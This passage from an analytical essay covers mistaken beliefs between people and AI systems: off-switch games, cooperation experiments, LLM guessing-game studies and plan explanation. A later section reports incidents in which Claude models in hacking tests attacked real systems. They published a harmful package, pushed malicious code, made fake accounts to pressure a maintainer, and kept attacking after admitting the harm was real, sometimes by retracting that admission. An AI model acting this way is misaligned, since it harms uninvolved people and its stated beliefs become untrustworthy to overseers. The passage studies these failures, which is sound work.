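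The system therefore has more reason to ask when it is less certain about the game, and less reason to ask when it doubts the person's judgement. That doubt can be mistaken. Suppose the stakes are equal, the system's best guess is right 80% of the time and the person is right 90% of the time. If the system thinks the person is right only 70% of the time, it acts alone and succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%.

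When two AI agents might get in each other's way, an agent can instead become more likely to ask the person as the person becomes less reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues study two agents that are unsure whether each has a dominant strategy or whether each one's best move depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. The effect appears for some of the agents' beliefs about which game they are playing. This is not a pure case of a shared goal, though, since the agents' interests conflict in the second game.

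### When neither side is mistaken

A person and an AI system can also fall short of the best outcome when neither has false beliefs. The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a standard model of whether an AI system will let a person stop it. The system can act, switch itself off, or wait for the person to approve the action or switch the system off. In the original game, the person knows everything the system knows and both want the same thing, so a system facing a rational person loses nothing by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for people who make errors, but it assumes that the game's parameters are common knowledge.

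*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side some private information, though both know the rules and start with the same probabilities. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The AI system has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and if the code doesn't run, both get a payoff of 0.

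| | Legacy code runs | Modern code runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the system always waits, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. Both do better if the system runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 7/4. The person can then infer from a wait that the code is modern. If the system could report the code type, the person could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2.

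Garber and colleagues prove that more communication does not always make the system wait more. The following invented example shows why. The system has one of three scripts, the person has one of three computers, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

| | Script X runs | Script Y runs | Script Z runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer 1** | −4 | 10 | 3 |
| **Computer 2** | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| **Computer 3** | −4 | −4 | −1 |

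If the system can't send messages, it does best to wait every time. The person approves on computers 1 and 2, and the average is 2.

Suppose the system can send one of two signals. It does best to use them to show the person whether it has X or Y, because confusing those two causes a large loss. If it also waited with Z, Z would have to share a signal with X or Y, and the person would then refuse it on a computer where it is worth 3. Running Z without approval risks a loss of only 1, on computer 3, so the system stops waiting when it has Z, and the average rises to about 2.78. With a third signal, it can wait every time again, and the average is about 2.89.

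The system is right to act without approval in these examples, judging by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may not include everything the person cares about. Someone who values being able to stop the system may prefer the lower average payoff.

### Missing information or a wrong model

Garber and colleagues also show that if both sides play as well as possible, giving either of them more information never lowers their payoff. More information can lower it if the person ignores what they could infer from the system's waiting. In one example, learning more about the situation leads such a person to refuse an action they would otherwise have approved, and the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The extra information would have done no harm if the person had understood that the system would wait only when the action was good.

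An AI system can hide information from a person without misleading them. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system which shares the person's goal may do best to withhold some observations, for example to signal something more important or to simplify a choice for someone who makes more errors when given every detail. If the person knows the system's rule for withholding, the missing observations leave them less certain, but their beliefs remain accurate on average. If they don't know the rule and take what they see at face value, they can end up with false beliefs.

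These results suggest asking whether the parties would still go wrong if each knew the facts the other knows but kept interpreting the other's behaviour in the same way.

| Failure | Cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The system runs legacy code on version 2.0 | Missing information | A way to say which type of code it has |
| The defending system acts alone because it underestimates the person | Wrong model of the person | A record of how often the person is right |
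| A teaching-aware robot marks an open lawn as closed | Wrong model of the person | Knowing that the person wasn't teaching |
| A robot makes poor tea, as literally requested | Wrong model of the robot | Working out what the person expected, or correcting the person's beliefs (model reconciliation) |
| The person refuses a good action because they ignore what waiting reveals | Wrong model of the system | Knowing when the system waits |

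More evidence can correct some wrong models. For example, a teaching-aware robot will eventually see a literal person walk across an open lawn. But in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, a party can remain wrong no matter how much it observes, because every model it considers is false.

A robot can also treat its doubts about the person as missing information and assign a probability to each kind of person. If it knows what share of people teach, it can ask about the lawn when that share is below one third and mark the lawn as closed otherwise. It then does at least as well as either fixed robot. This works only if the robot's list includes the person's actual kind, and the coloured-tile experiment suggests that "literal", "teaching" and mixtures of the two are not enough.

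## What people believe about an AI partner

When a person and a robot share a task, either can spoil it by having a wrong model of the other. Experimenters can study what people believe about an AI system by having them play games against it for money and asking what they expect it to do.

### A guessing game against two language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, which is shared if players tie. Two-thirds of the average can't be above 67, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If nobody does, it can't be above 44, and so on down to zero, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. But most people stop after a few steps, so a player's best guess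 depends on how many steps they think the others will take.

The students first played against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. Their mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half of them guessed lower against the models, while 38% guessed higher. The number who chose zero rose from 3 to 11.

Six of those 11 students explained that the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate so that all three players would share the prize. This expectation is strange because the prize is fixed at £3, so cooperating can't increase it. But three of these four students were among the strongest reasoners in the experiment's other tasks, so they probably understood the rules.

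Both models in fact guessed 50. ChatGPT justified this with a strategy it called the "centipede game", which is the name of a different game. The models' prompt also differed slightly from the description given to the students. It mentioned two "anonymous players", whereas the students knew exactly which opponents they faced.

The students who chose zero were wrong about the models, but they won anyway. If a student guesses *x* and both models guess 50, the average is (*x* + 100)/3 and the target is 2(*x* + 100)/9. A guess below 50 wins if the target is below the midpoint between *x* and 50:

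2(*x* + 100)/9 < (*x* + 50)/2.

This simplifies to *x* > −10, which is true of every guess the rules allow. For example, a guess of zero makes the target about 22.2, so zero misses it by 22.2 and 50 misses it by 27.8. A student who guessed zero expecting a three-way tie, worth £1, therefore won the full £3. The false belief didn't reduce the student's winnings, but that was partly luck. If one model had guessed 20 and the other 50, the target would have been about 15.6, and zero would have lost to 20.

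The difference between 29 and 23 is also less certain than it looks. Every student played against people before playing against the models, so some may have guessed lower the second time because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference falls to about 4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The share of students choosing zero still triples, from 5.6% to 16.7%, but that result is borderline. Barak and Costa-Gomes also report reasons only for the students who chose zero, so we don't know what the other 61 expected.

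The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which are now old. Current models reason far better, and people have much more experience with them, so both the models' guesses and people's expectations may have changed.

### Two reasons to cooperate less with a machine

The guessing game shows what some people expect from an AI system, but its players have nothing to gain from cooperating. In games where players can gain from cooperating, people often cooperate less with a machine than they would with another person, which researchers call the machine penalty.

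One possible reason is that the person wrongly expects the machine to defect. Evidence about the machine could correct this misperception.

The person may instead predict the machine correctly but care less about its payoff than about a human partner's. An informed outsider would include that preference in the payoff table too, so the person has not misperceived anything. Telling them more about how the machine behaves would not change their choice.

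In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations. They recruited about 1,000 people online in the United States for four games, each played once. Some participants had a human partner, and the others had an AI partner that they were told was being developed to reason similarly to humans. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so participants who expected both kinds of partner to cooperate equally often were right.

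In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can cooperate, which gives each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The other games were a prisoner's dilemma, chicken and a stag hunt.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
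|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations is statistically significant. The clearest evidence comes from the second players in the trust game. Only 34% reciprocated trust when their partner was an AI, compared with 75% when their partner was a person. These players already knew that their partner had trusted them, so a wrong forecast of the partner's move can't explain the gap.

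In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, players chose without knowing their partner's move, so expectations could still matter. But even among players who expected cooperation, fewer cooperated with an AI than with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 54% with an AI and 71% with a person.

The stag hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperator wins by 50 points to 0, but would have earned 100 by cooperating. Few people gave up points to outscore their partner, and the drop in cooperation from 86% to 80% was not significant. People did seem willing to take advantage of an AI when they gained by it.

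The size of the penalty varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. Among second players in the trust game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, the figures were 41% and 42%. Neither difference was significant, though the 10-point gap in the trust game is compatible with a small penalty. The combined data suggest that any penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

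People in Japan and the United States expected roughly as much cooperation from an AI as from a person, so expectations can't account for the contrast. But people who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, on a scale from 0 to 6. This difference fits an explanation based on preferences, although people gave the ratings after choosing and seeing the result.

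### Who gets the machine's money?

A player may know that an AI has cooperated but not whether anyone will receive its points. Someone who thinks no one will receive them has little reason to be generous. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined 160 studies in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* and found that in 132 of them, the experimenters told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings.

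Their own experiment had 1,198 participants, 899 of whom made decisions. Some decision-makers played a dictator game, in which one person chooses between two ways of dividing money and the partner can't respond. Others played a game in which the partner moved first. Each decision-maker made 30 choices, usually with a machine as the partner, and what they were told about the machine's money varied.

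| Partner and recipient of its money | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A person, who keeps the money | 30% |
| A machine, with the money going to another participant | 24% |
| A machine, with the money going to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine that "earns" the money, so nobody is paid | 13% |
| A machine, with the instructions saying nobody gets the money | 9% |
| A machine, with no information about the money | 14% |

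Participants did not have to predict the machine's next move, so the differences show how much they cared about whoever would receive the money. A person who withholds money from a machine because they know that nobody would receive it is acting on a true belief.

Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight people put on a partner's payoff when they were ahead of the partner. In a simplified version of their formula, a person who is ahead values an outcome at

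(1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff.

The average estimate of *w* was 0.35 for a human partner, about 0.25 for a machine whose money went to a person, and close to zero for a machine with no human recipient. For the second player in the trust game, cooperating is worth 70 and taking everything is worth 100(1 − *w*), so cooperating is better if *w* is above 0.3. A player with these average weights would repay a person's trust but not that of a machine with no human recipient. This is only a rough check because the estimates come from other games and other people, but it shows that a difference in preferences could produce a penalty as large as the one in the trust game.

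People can still have false beliefs about who gets the machine's money. Among participants who were told nothing about this, 42% thought that nobody got it. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no money at stake, and only 18% thought so. The belief may have been more common among players because it gave them an excuse to be selfish.

Outside the laboratory, the belief that nobody is on the other side is often wrong, because a company usually earns the money that its machine brings in. A customer who holds this belief has left a player out of their subjective game, as did the shopper who overlooked the retailer behind a chatbot. The customer's low concern for "the machine" may come from this misperception, and learning who benefits could change what they do.

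### When people expect less than they get

People sometimes expect less cooperation from an AI than from a person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which an early-2023 version of ChatGPT made decisions for participants, who received the resulting payoffs. In the main treatments, each person made one choice in case their partner was deciding for themselves and another in case ChatGPT was deciding for the partner.

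In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated with a person and 49% with ChatGPT. In a trust game, 74% were willing to trust a person and 62% ChatGPT. In the stag hunt, cooperation was 76% with a person and 70% with ChatGPT. Karpus and colleagues also found a six-point gap in their stag hunt, but their sample of 205 people was probably too small to distinguish it from chance.

Participants also rated the AI as somewhat less trustworthy and cooperative than people, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. For the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, this was the wrong way round, because ChatGPT cooperated every time. (Their suspicion was more reasonable in the trust game, where ChatGPT often failed to repay trust.)

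In the stag hunt, mistaken distrust can lower both players' payoffs. Each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Because ChatGPT cooperated, the 30% who defected against it got 5 each instead of 8, and the person it was playing for got 1 instead of 8. Indifference to that person's payoff doesn't fully explain these defections, since even a selfish player who trusted ChatGPT to cooperate would have cooperated.

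Correcting people's beliefs about whether ChatGPT will cooperate might not help in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player who learns that ChatGPT always cooperates still does better by defecting, with a payoff of 8 instead of 5. The correction would matter to people who want to return cooperation but doubt that ChatGPT will cooperate.

The experiment also suggests that people care less about their partner when ChatGPT makes the partner's decisions. Participants said they cared less about equality in that case. In the trust game, they repaid an average of 2.35 out of 6 when ChatGPT had decided to trust them, and 2.55 when a person had. In both cases they knew the partner's move, and a real person received the money. Simply putting a machine between two people seems to make them slightly less generous, as von Schenk and colleagues also found.

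False beliefs and weaker concern therefore both seem to play a part, but Dvorak and colleagues could not establish how much each contributes. People gave general ratings of trustworthiness after the games, so some may have rated the AI badly to justify how they had treated it.

People in these experiments had little or no chance to talk to the AI. Anwar and Georgalos (2026, *Playing Against the Machine*) found no penalty when people could chat with an AI.

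### Partners who don't know they are playing a machine

If people cooperate less because they know their partner is a machine, hiding that fact should remove the difference. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) paired people with a learning algorithm without revealing whether their partner was a person or a machine. When players could exchange preset messages, people reached mutual cooperation with the algorithm about as often as with each other, and many could not tell which kind of partner they had.

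Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of disclosing whether a partner is a machine in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a related algorithm. About half were told the truth about their partner and the rest were misled, so some people played a machine they thought was human, and others played a human they thought was a machine.

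People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the algorithm and 41% with a human partner. The algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave some lapses and punished prolonged defection, which kept cooperation steady while it declined between people. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a machine, whether or not it was, and this cancelled the algorithm's advantage. Mistaking the algorithm for a human therefore helped cooperation, through the mutual restraint described earlier.

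Because the labels were sometimes false, the experiment can separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behaviour, but it can't show why the label mattered, since nobody asked participants what they expected their partner to do. The label made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third, even when the partner had made the same moves. People who cooperated more with the algorithm also tended to earn more, so those who cooperated less were generally not exploiting it successfully. This suggests that they misjudged how the algorithm would respond, although a correlation can't prove it.

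Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also told 190 other people that the data suggested they would be better off treating the machine like a human. The advice made essentially no difference. People may not have believed it, or they may have had a reason other than money for not cooperating more.

People's distrust of the machine could also make it less cooperative. The algorithm began with a target payoff of 3 per round, the amount for mutual cooperation, and lowered the target when it earned less. A lower target made the algorithm less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People defected more when they knew they were playing a machine, so the target fell further. A person who expected little from the machine could then see it cooperate less and conclude that they had been right.

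The penalty disappeared when people were unsure whether a language model was making their partner's decision. In some of Dvorak and colleagues' treatments, participants knew only that their partner might have delegated the decision to ChatGPT. They behaved much as they did towards people, even though they expected many partners to delegate. Partners delegated slightly more often when they could do it secretly, in 41% of decisions instead of 38%.

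*Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few undercover programs that always cooperate can raise cooperation in larger groups, but that other experiments with hidden programs found no improvement. In one study where people could identify the programs, mixed groups did no better than groups made up only of people.

### The objection to hiding the machine

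Even if concealment increases cooperation, it deceives people about something they may care about. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people affected must be the ones to decide whether to allow it, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine. People would have to agree on a general policy in advance and accept that they won't know when it applies to them.

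The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, commenting in Nature Middle East (2019) on the experiment, preferred a default "right to know in most situations", or at least when the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hiding that a partner is a machine to the screens orchestras use in auditions to keep the jury from seeing who is playing, but acknowledge that hiding a machine is harder to justify. A screen hides facts about a musician that should not affect the jury's decision, whereas people can have a good reason to treat a machine differently, for instance if nobody would receive the money that a generous player gives up. If the machine penalty comes from such a preference, concealment leads people to make sacrifices they would not have chosen. If it comes from unfounded distrust, concealment may leave them better off, although it replaces one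 false belief with another.

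## What AI systems assume about people and about their situation

AI systems can misjudge people just as badly as people often misjudge AI partners. Researchers can test what a model assumes about the other players by changing what they tell it about them and seeing whether its choices change.

### How low to guess against people

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) gave 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the guessing game that Barak and Costa-Gomes used with students. The guess closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. One prompt described the opponents as humans, another as other AI models, and a third as AI models "like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times.

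Kim counted 21 of the 28 models as distinguishing between their opponents. These models typically guessed 20 against people and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller. GPT-3.5 typically guessed 50 against every opponent, the same number it guessed against Barak and Costa-Gomes's students.

Kim concludes that the 21 models treat themselves as the most rational players, other AIs as less rational and people as the least. The evidence that they rank people last is strong, because all 21 guessed higher against people than against AIs. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is weaker. Their guesses against "other AI models" and against models "like you" differed by only about one point on average, and 13 of the 21 had the same typical guess for both. A strong model also has a good reason to guess lower against its equals, since "other AI models"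 could include weak ones like GPT-3.5.

Expecting less of people isn't necessarily a mistake. In a large group, 20 is the best guess if the others average 30. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29 against other people, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts the usual human first-round average at about 37. The models' assumptions about people were therefore about right, or slightly overestimated their strategic reasoning.

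The models' assumptions about each other were further off. Across all 28 models, the mean guess against other AIs was about 8.6. If they all played together, the target would be about 5.8, and a guess of 6 would beat the zero that many models chose.

Kim calls the result self-awareness, but defines this only as changing one's guesses to suit the opponent. A model might do that by repeating claims from its training text about how people and computers play. Kim also warns that the results come from a single game and may depend on the wording of the prompts.

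The paper suggests that models with a low opinion of human reasoning may discount what people tell them. The experiment didn't test this. If they do, they would ask for help too rarely, like the system in Dable-Heath and colleagues' model that underestimates how often the person is right.

### A partner that changes between versions

Affonso's study tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, auctions and bargaining. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the cooperation games their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6).

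Cooperation also changed greatly between versions of the same product, and in opposite directions at two companies:

| Product line | Oldest version tested | Next version | Newest version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

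Affonso follows the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models down to GPT-5 Nano, but Nano is smaller than Mini, so that comparison mixes the effects of model age and size. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Even so, cooperation fell eightfold from one Mini model to another.

The extremes are harder to compare. Nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat, and only once in each combination of game and strategy. The other 16 models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate less against hostile opponents, which could explain part of the gap. But the two models also responded very differently to the same move, since after an opponent had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%.

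Because of these differences, a person's expectations of an AI partner go out of date when the model changes. Suppose someone plays 100 rounds with GPT-4o Mini, the company switches to GPT-5 Mini without their noticing, and they play 100 more. If they judge their partner by its whole record, they expect it to cooperate 28% of the time, but it now cooperates about 6% of the time.

As in the assurance game, mistaken distrust can last longer than mistaken trust. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 83.6% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, but 0.3% of the time after a defection. Someone who learned to defect against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and kept doing so, would see Gemini 3 Flash defect almost every time and conclude that nothing had changed. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium. With the arms race payoffs, they would get about 1 per round, compared with about 2.5 from steady cooperation.

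Expectations about a model can also be wrong within a single version. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro's first nine rounds would therefore be a poor guide to its tenth, just as a perfect record of asking for permission would be in the repeated delegation example.

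The models in this study chose between options labelled with neutral letters, and Affonso did not test other framings at scale. A company's instructions to a model could change these rates again.

### Agents with explicit beliefs about the other player

A designer could try to improve an AI system's picture of people by making it work out what the other player thinks before it acts. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) presents agents that do this with hypergames. The agent reads a description of the game, and a language model predicts the opponent's move and explains its prediction. The program counts the nested beliefs in the explanation ("she thinks that I think...") and records a subjective game of that depth. The agent then chooses its own move.

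In one test, the agents played a two-player version of the guessing game. With two players, the target is a third of the sum of the guesses. This is always closer to the lower guess, so a player who chooses zero can't lose. Many people miss this. In an earlier experiment, 132 students guessed 35.6 on average, and 130 professionals with training in game theory guessed 27.7 on average.

| Player | Average guess | Average number of nested beliefs |
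|---|---|---|
| Students | 35.6 | Not measured |
| Professionals | 27.7 | Not measured |
| Agent with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 2.17 |
| Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 2.17 |
| Agent with GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 2.57 |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 11.2 | 2.27 |

The Haiku agent came close to the human average, but the hypergame probably doesn't explain why. The Haiku and Sonnet agents had the same average reasoning depth, but their guesses differed by almost seven points. GPT-4o's guesses would normally indicate nearly four steps of reasoning, but its explanations contained about two. In this design, the agent bases its move only on the predicted guess, so the recorded depth describes its reasoning but doesn't affect its choice. Trencsenyi and colleagues also didn't test the same agents without the hypergame, a comparison that would have shown whether it helped.

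An average can also hide large differences. About 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals chose zero, but none of the agents ever did.

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) dropped the explicit analysis of nested beliefs in a follow-up, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, and compared 25 versions of their agents with people. The best version matched the average human depth of reasoning to within 0.02 of a step, but the spread of guesses was much less human. Even for the version with the closest spread, the guesses would have to move by an average of 14 points to match the human distribution. More elaborate agents weren't consistently more like people.

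Neither experiment tests the problem that hypergames were designed for. Everyone in the guessing game knows the same rules, options and prizes, and can be wrong only about how far the other player will think ahead. The results therefore can't show whether this kind of agent would notice that a person had overlooked an option or wanted something other than what the agent assumed.

### When a model misreads its situation

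The most serious recent cases of AI systems acting on a mistaken view of their situation come from security tests, in which a model has to break into a practice network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during such tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it on. The people running the tests had therefore given the models a false description of the game from the start.

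Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but treated it as a permitted target because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. It published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed the package.

In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that what the models wrote about their own beliefs did not justify such a strong claim.

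A separate incident occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

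All of these models had been told to carry out some kind of attack, and Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the incidents raise the question of whether an AI system that oversteps has misunderstood the situation or has understood it and gone ahead anyway.

### Mistaken game or different preferences?

As with Austria-Hungary in 1914, behaviour alone can't answer that question. Suppose finishing the task is worth *b* to a system, harming a real outsider costs it *c* by its own ranking, and it acts as though the target is real with probability *r*. It attacks if

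*b* > *rc*.

If *b* is 3, a system with *c* = 30 and *r* = 5% attacks, because its expected cost is only 1.5. A system with *c* = 1 and *r* = 100% also attacks, because its expected cost is 1. The first system would not have attacked if it had known that *r* was really 100%, since its expected cost would have been 30. The second already knows this and attacks anyway. An analyst who works backwards from the attack, as Trencsenyi's program does from other outcomes, would find both explanations.

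An experiment can tell the two systems apart by changing only their belief about whether the target is real. If both learn for certain that it is, the first faces a penalty of 30 and stops, while the second carries on.

Anthropic reran parts of the incident with Opus 4.7, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model went ahead significantly less often, which suggests that a mistake about what was allowed contributed to the original attack.

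### Telling the model that the target is real

Mythos 5 responded differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. Models often continue long tasks from a summary of their earlier work, so the researchers could change what the model knew by editing its summary. They made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator supplied the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

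They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. After about four edits, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits.

In the formula, this looks like a system with a low *c*, because its behaviour stayed the same as the evidence that the target was real increased. An explicit ban had far more effect. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. This could mean Mythos 5 gives more weight to a direct prohibition than to the harm itself.

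Anthropic's reruns complicate that explanation. In the software library incident, clues that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to write that the internet might be real, but didn't significantly change what it did. When a line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet, however, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of the reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead, which it would have had no reason to do if it had no concern for real targets.

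A single value of *c* only slightly above *b* could explain both results. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 3.2, a system attacks when it is 90% sure that the target is real and stops when it is certain. That preference would still be worrying, since the system would accept a very high risk of harming someone to finish an exercise.

The clues may instead have changed what the model said without changing the picture it acted on. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a researcher can't measure *r* by asking the model, and the usual assumption that each party has one subjective game may not hold for it.

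The timing of information also matters. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the record that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came last, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time, although the reminder was still in the record. Fixed beliefs and preferences would not produce this difference.

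### When the belief follows the action

The formula treats *r* and *b* as independent, but a wish to finish the task can also affect how a model interprets the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output from the software library incident, one piece at a time and without the rest. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps.

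The copies had no plan to defend, but they also lacked the rest of the record, including the original statement that there was no internet access. Von Schenk and colleagues found a similar bias in people's beliefs about who receives a machine's money.

The direction of the model's errors also suggests bias. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Confusion alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

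When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of these cases. In 56%, it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated.

Mythos 5 is the most extreme case, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

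The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays. This might reflect better preferences, but its reasoning also mentioned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that mention this generally don't attack. Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, is therefore hard to interpret. A model may hold back because it gives weight to the harm or because it believes the situation is a test of whether it will attack. To distinguish these reasons, researchers would also have to change that belief, which is difficult when the replay really is a test.

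## Ways to bring the two pictures closer

Evidence that the maintainer was a real person changed Mythos 5's answers to researchers' questions, but not its behavior when it resumed the task. So a correction can fail to change behavior even when the recipient can repeat it. For simple planning problems, researchers can at least work out exactly what a correction must contain.

### The smallest explanation that works

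*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who watches a robot do something that seems pointless. Model reconciliation means changing the person's picture of the robot until its plan makes sense to them.

A model in this theory lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action it gives the conditions that must hold beforehand, the effects and the cost. *M*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's model, and *M*<sub>H</sub> is what the person takes that model to be. *C*(π, *M*) is the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The robot's plan π is the cheapest in its own model, but it puzzles the person if

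*C*(π, *M*<sub>H</sub>) > *C*\*(*M*<sub>H</sub>).

An explanation is a set of changes to *M*<sub>H</sub>, each of which must bring it closer to *M*<sub>R</sub>. The explanation is complete if π is an optimal plan in the changed model. A program searches for the smallest complete explanation by trying single changes first, then pairs, and so on.

Suppose the AI system in the delegation example asks for permission to open the file. The person thinks it can already open every file, so they expect two steps (open the file and update the records), and the system's three-step plan seems longer than necessary. Adding one fact to the person's model, that opening this file requires permission, rules out the two-step plan and makes sense of the request. The person may also be wrong about where the file is stored, but the explanation doesn't need to correct that error.

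The explanation can also leave out the password. If the system's own model heavily penalizes using the password, its best plan is to ask. Asking is also the best plan in the person's corrected model, which contains no workaround. An explanation can therefore be complete in this sense and still leave the person unaware of the option that could hurt them most.

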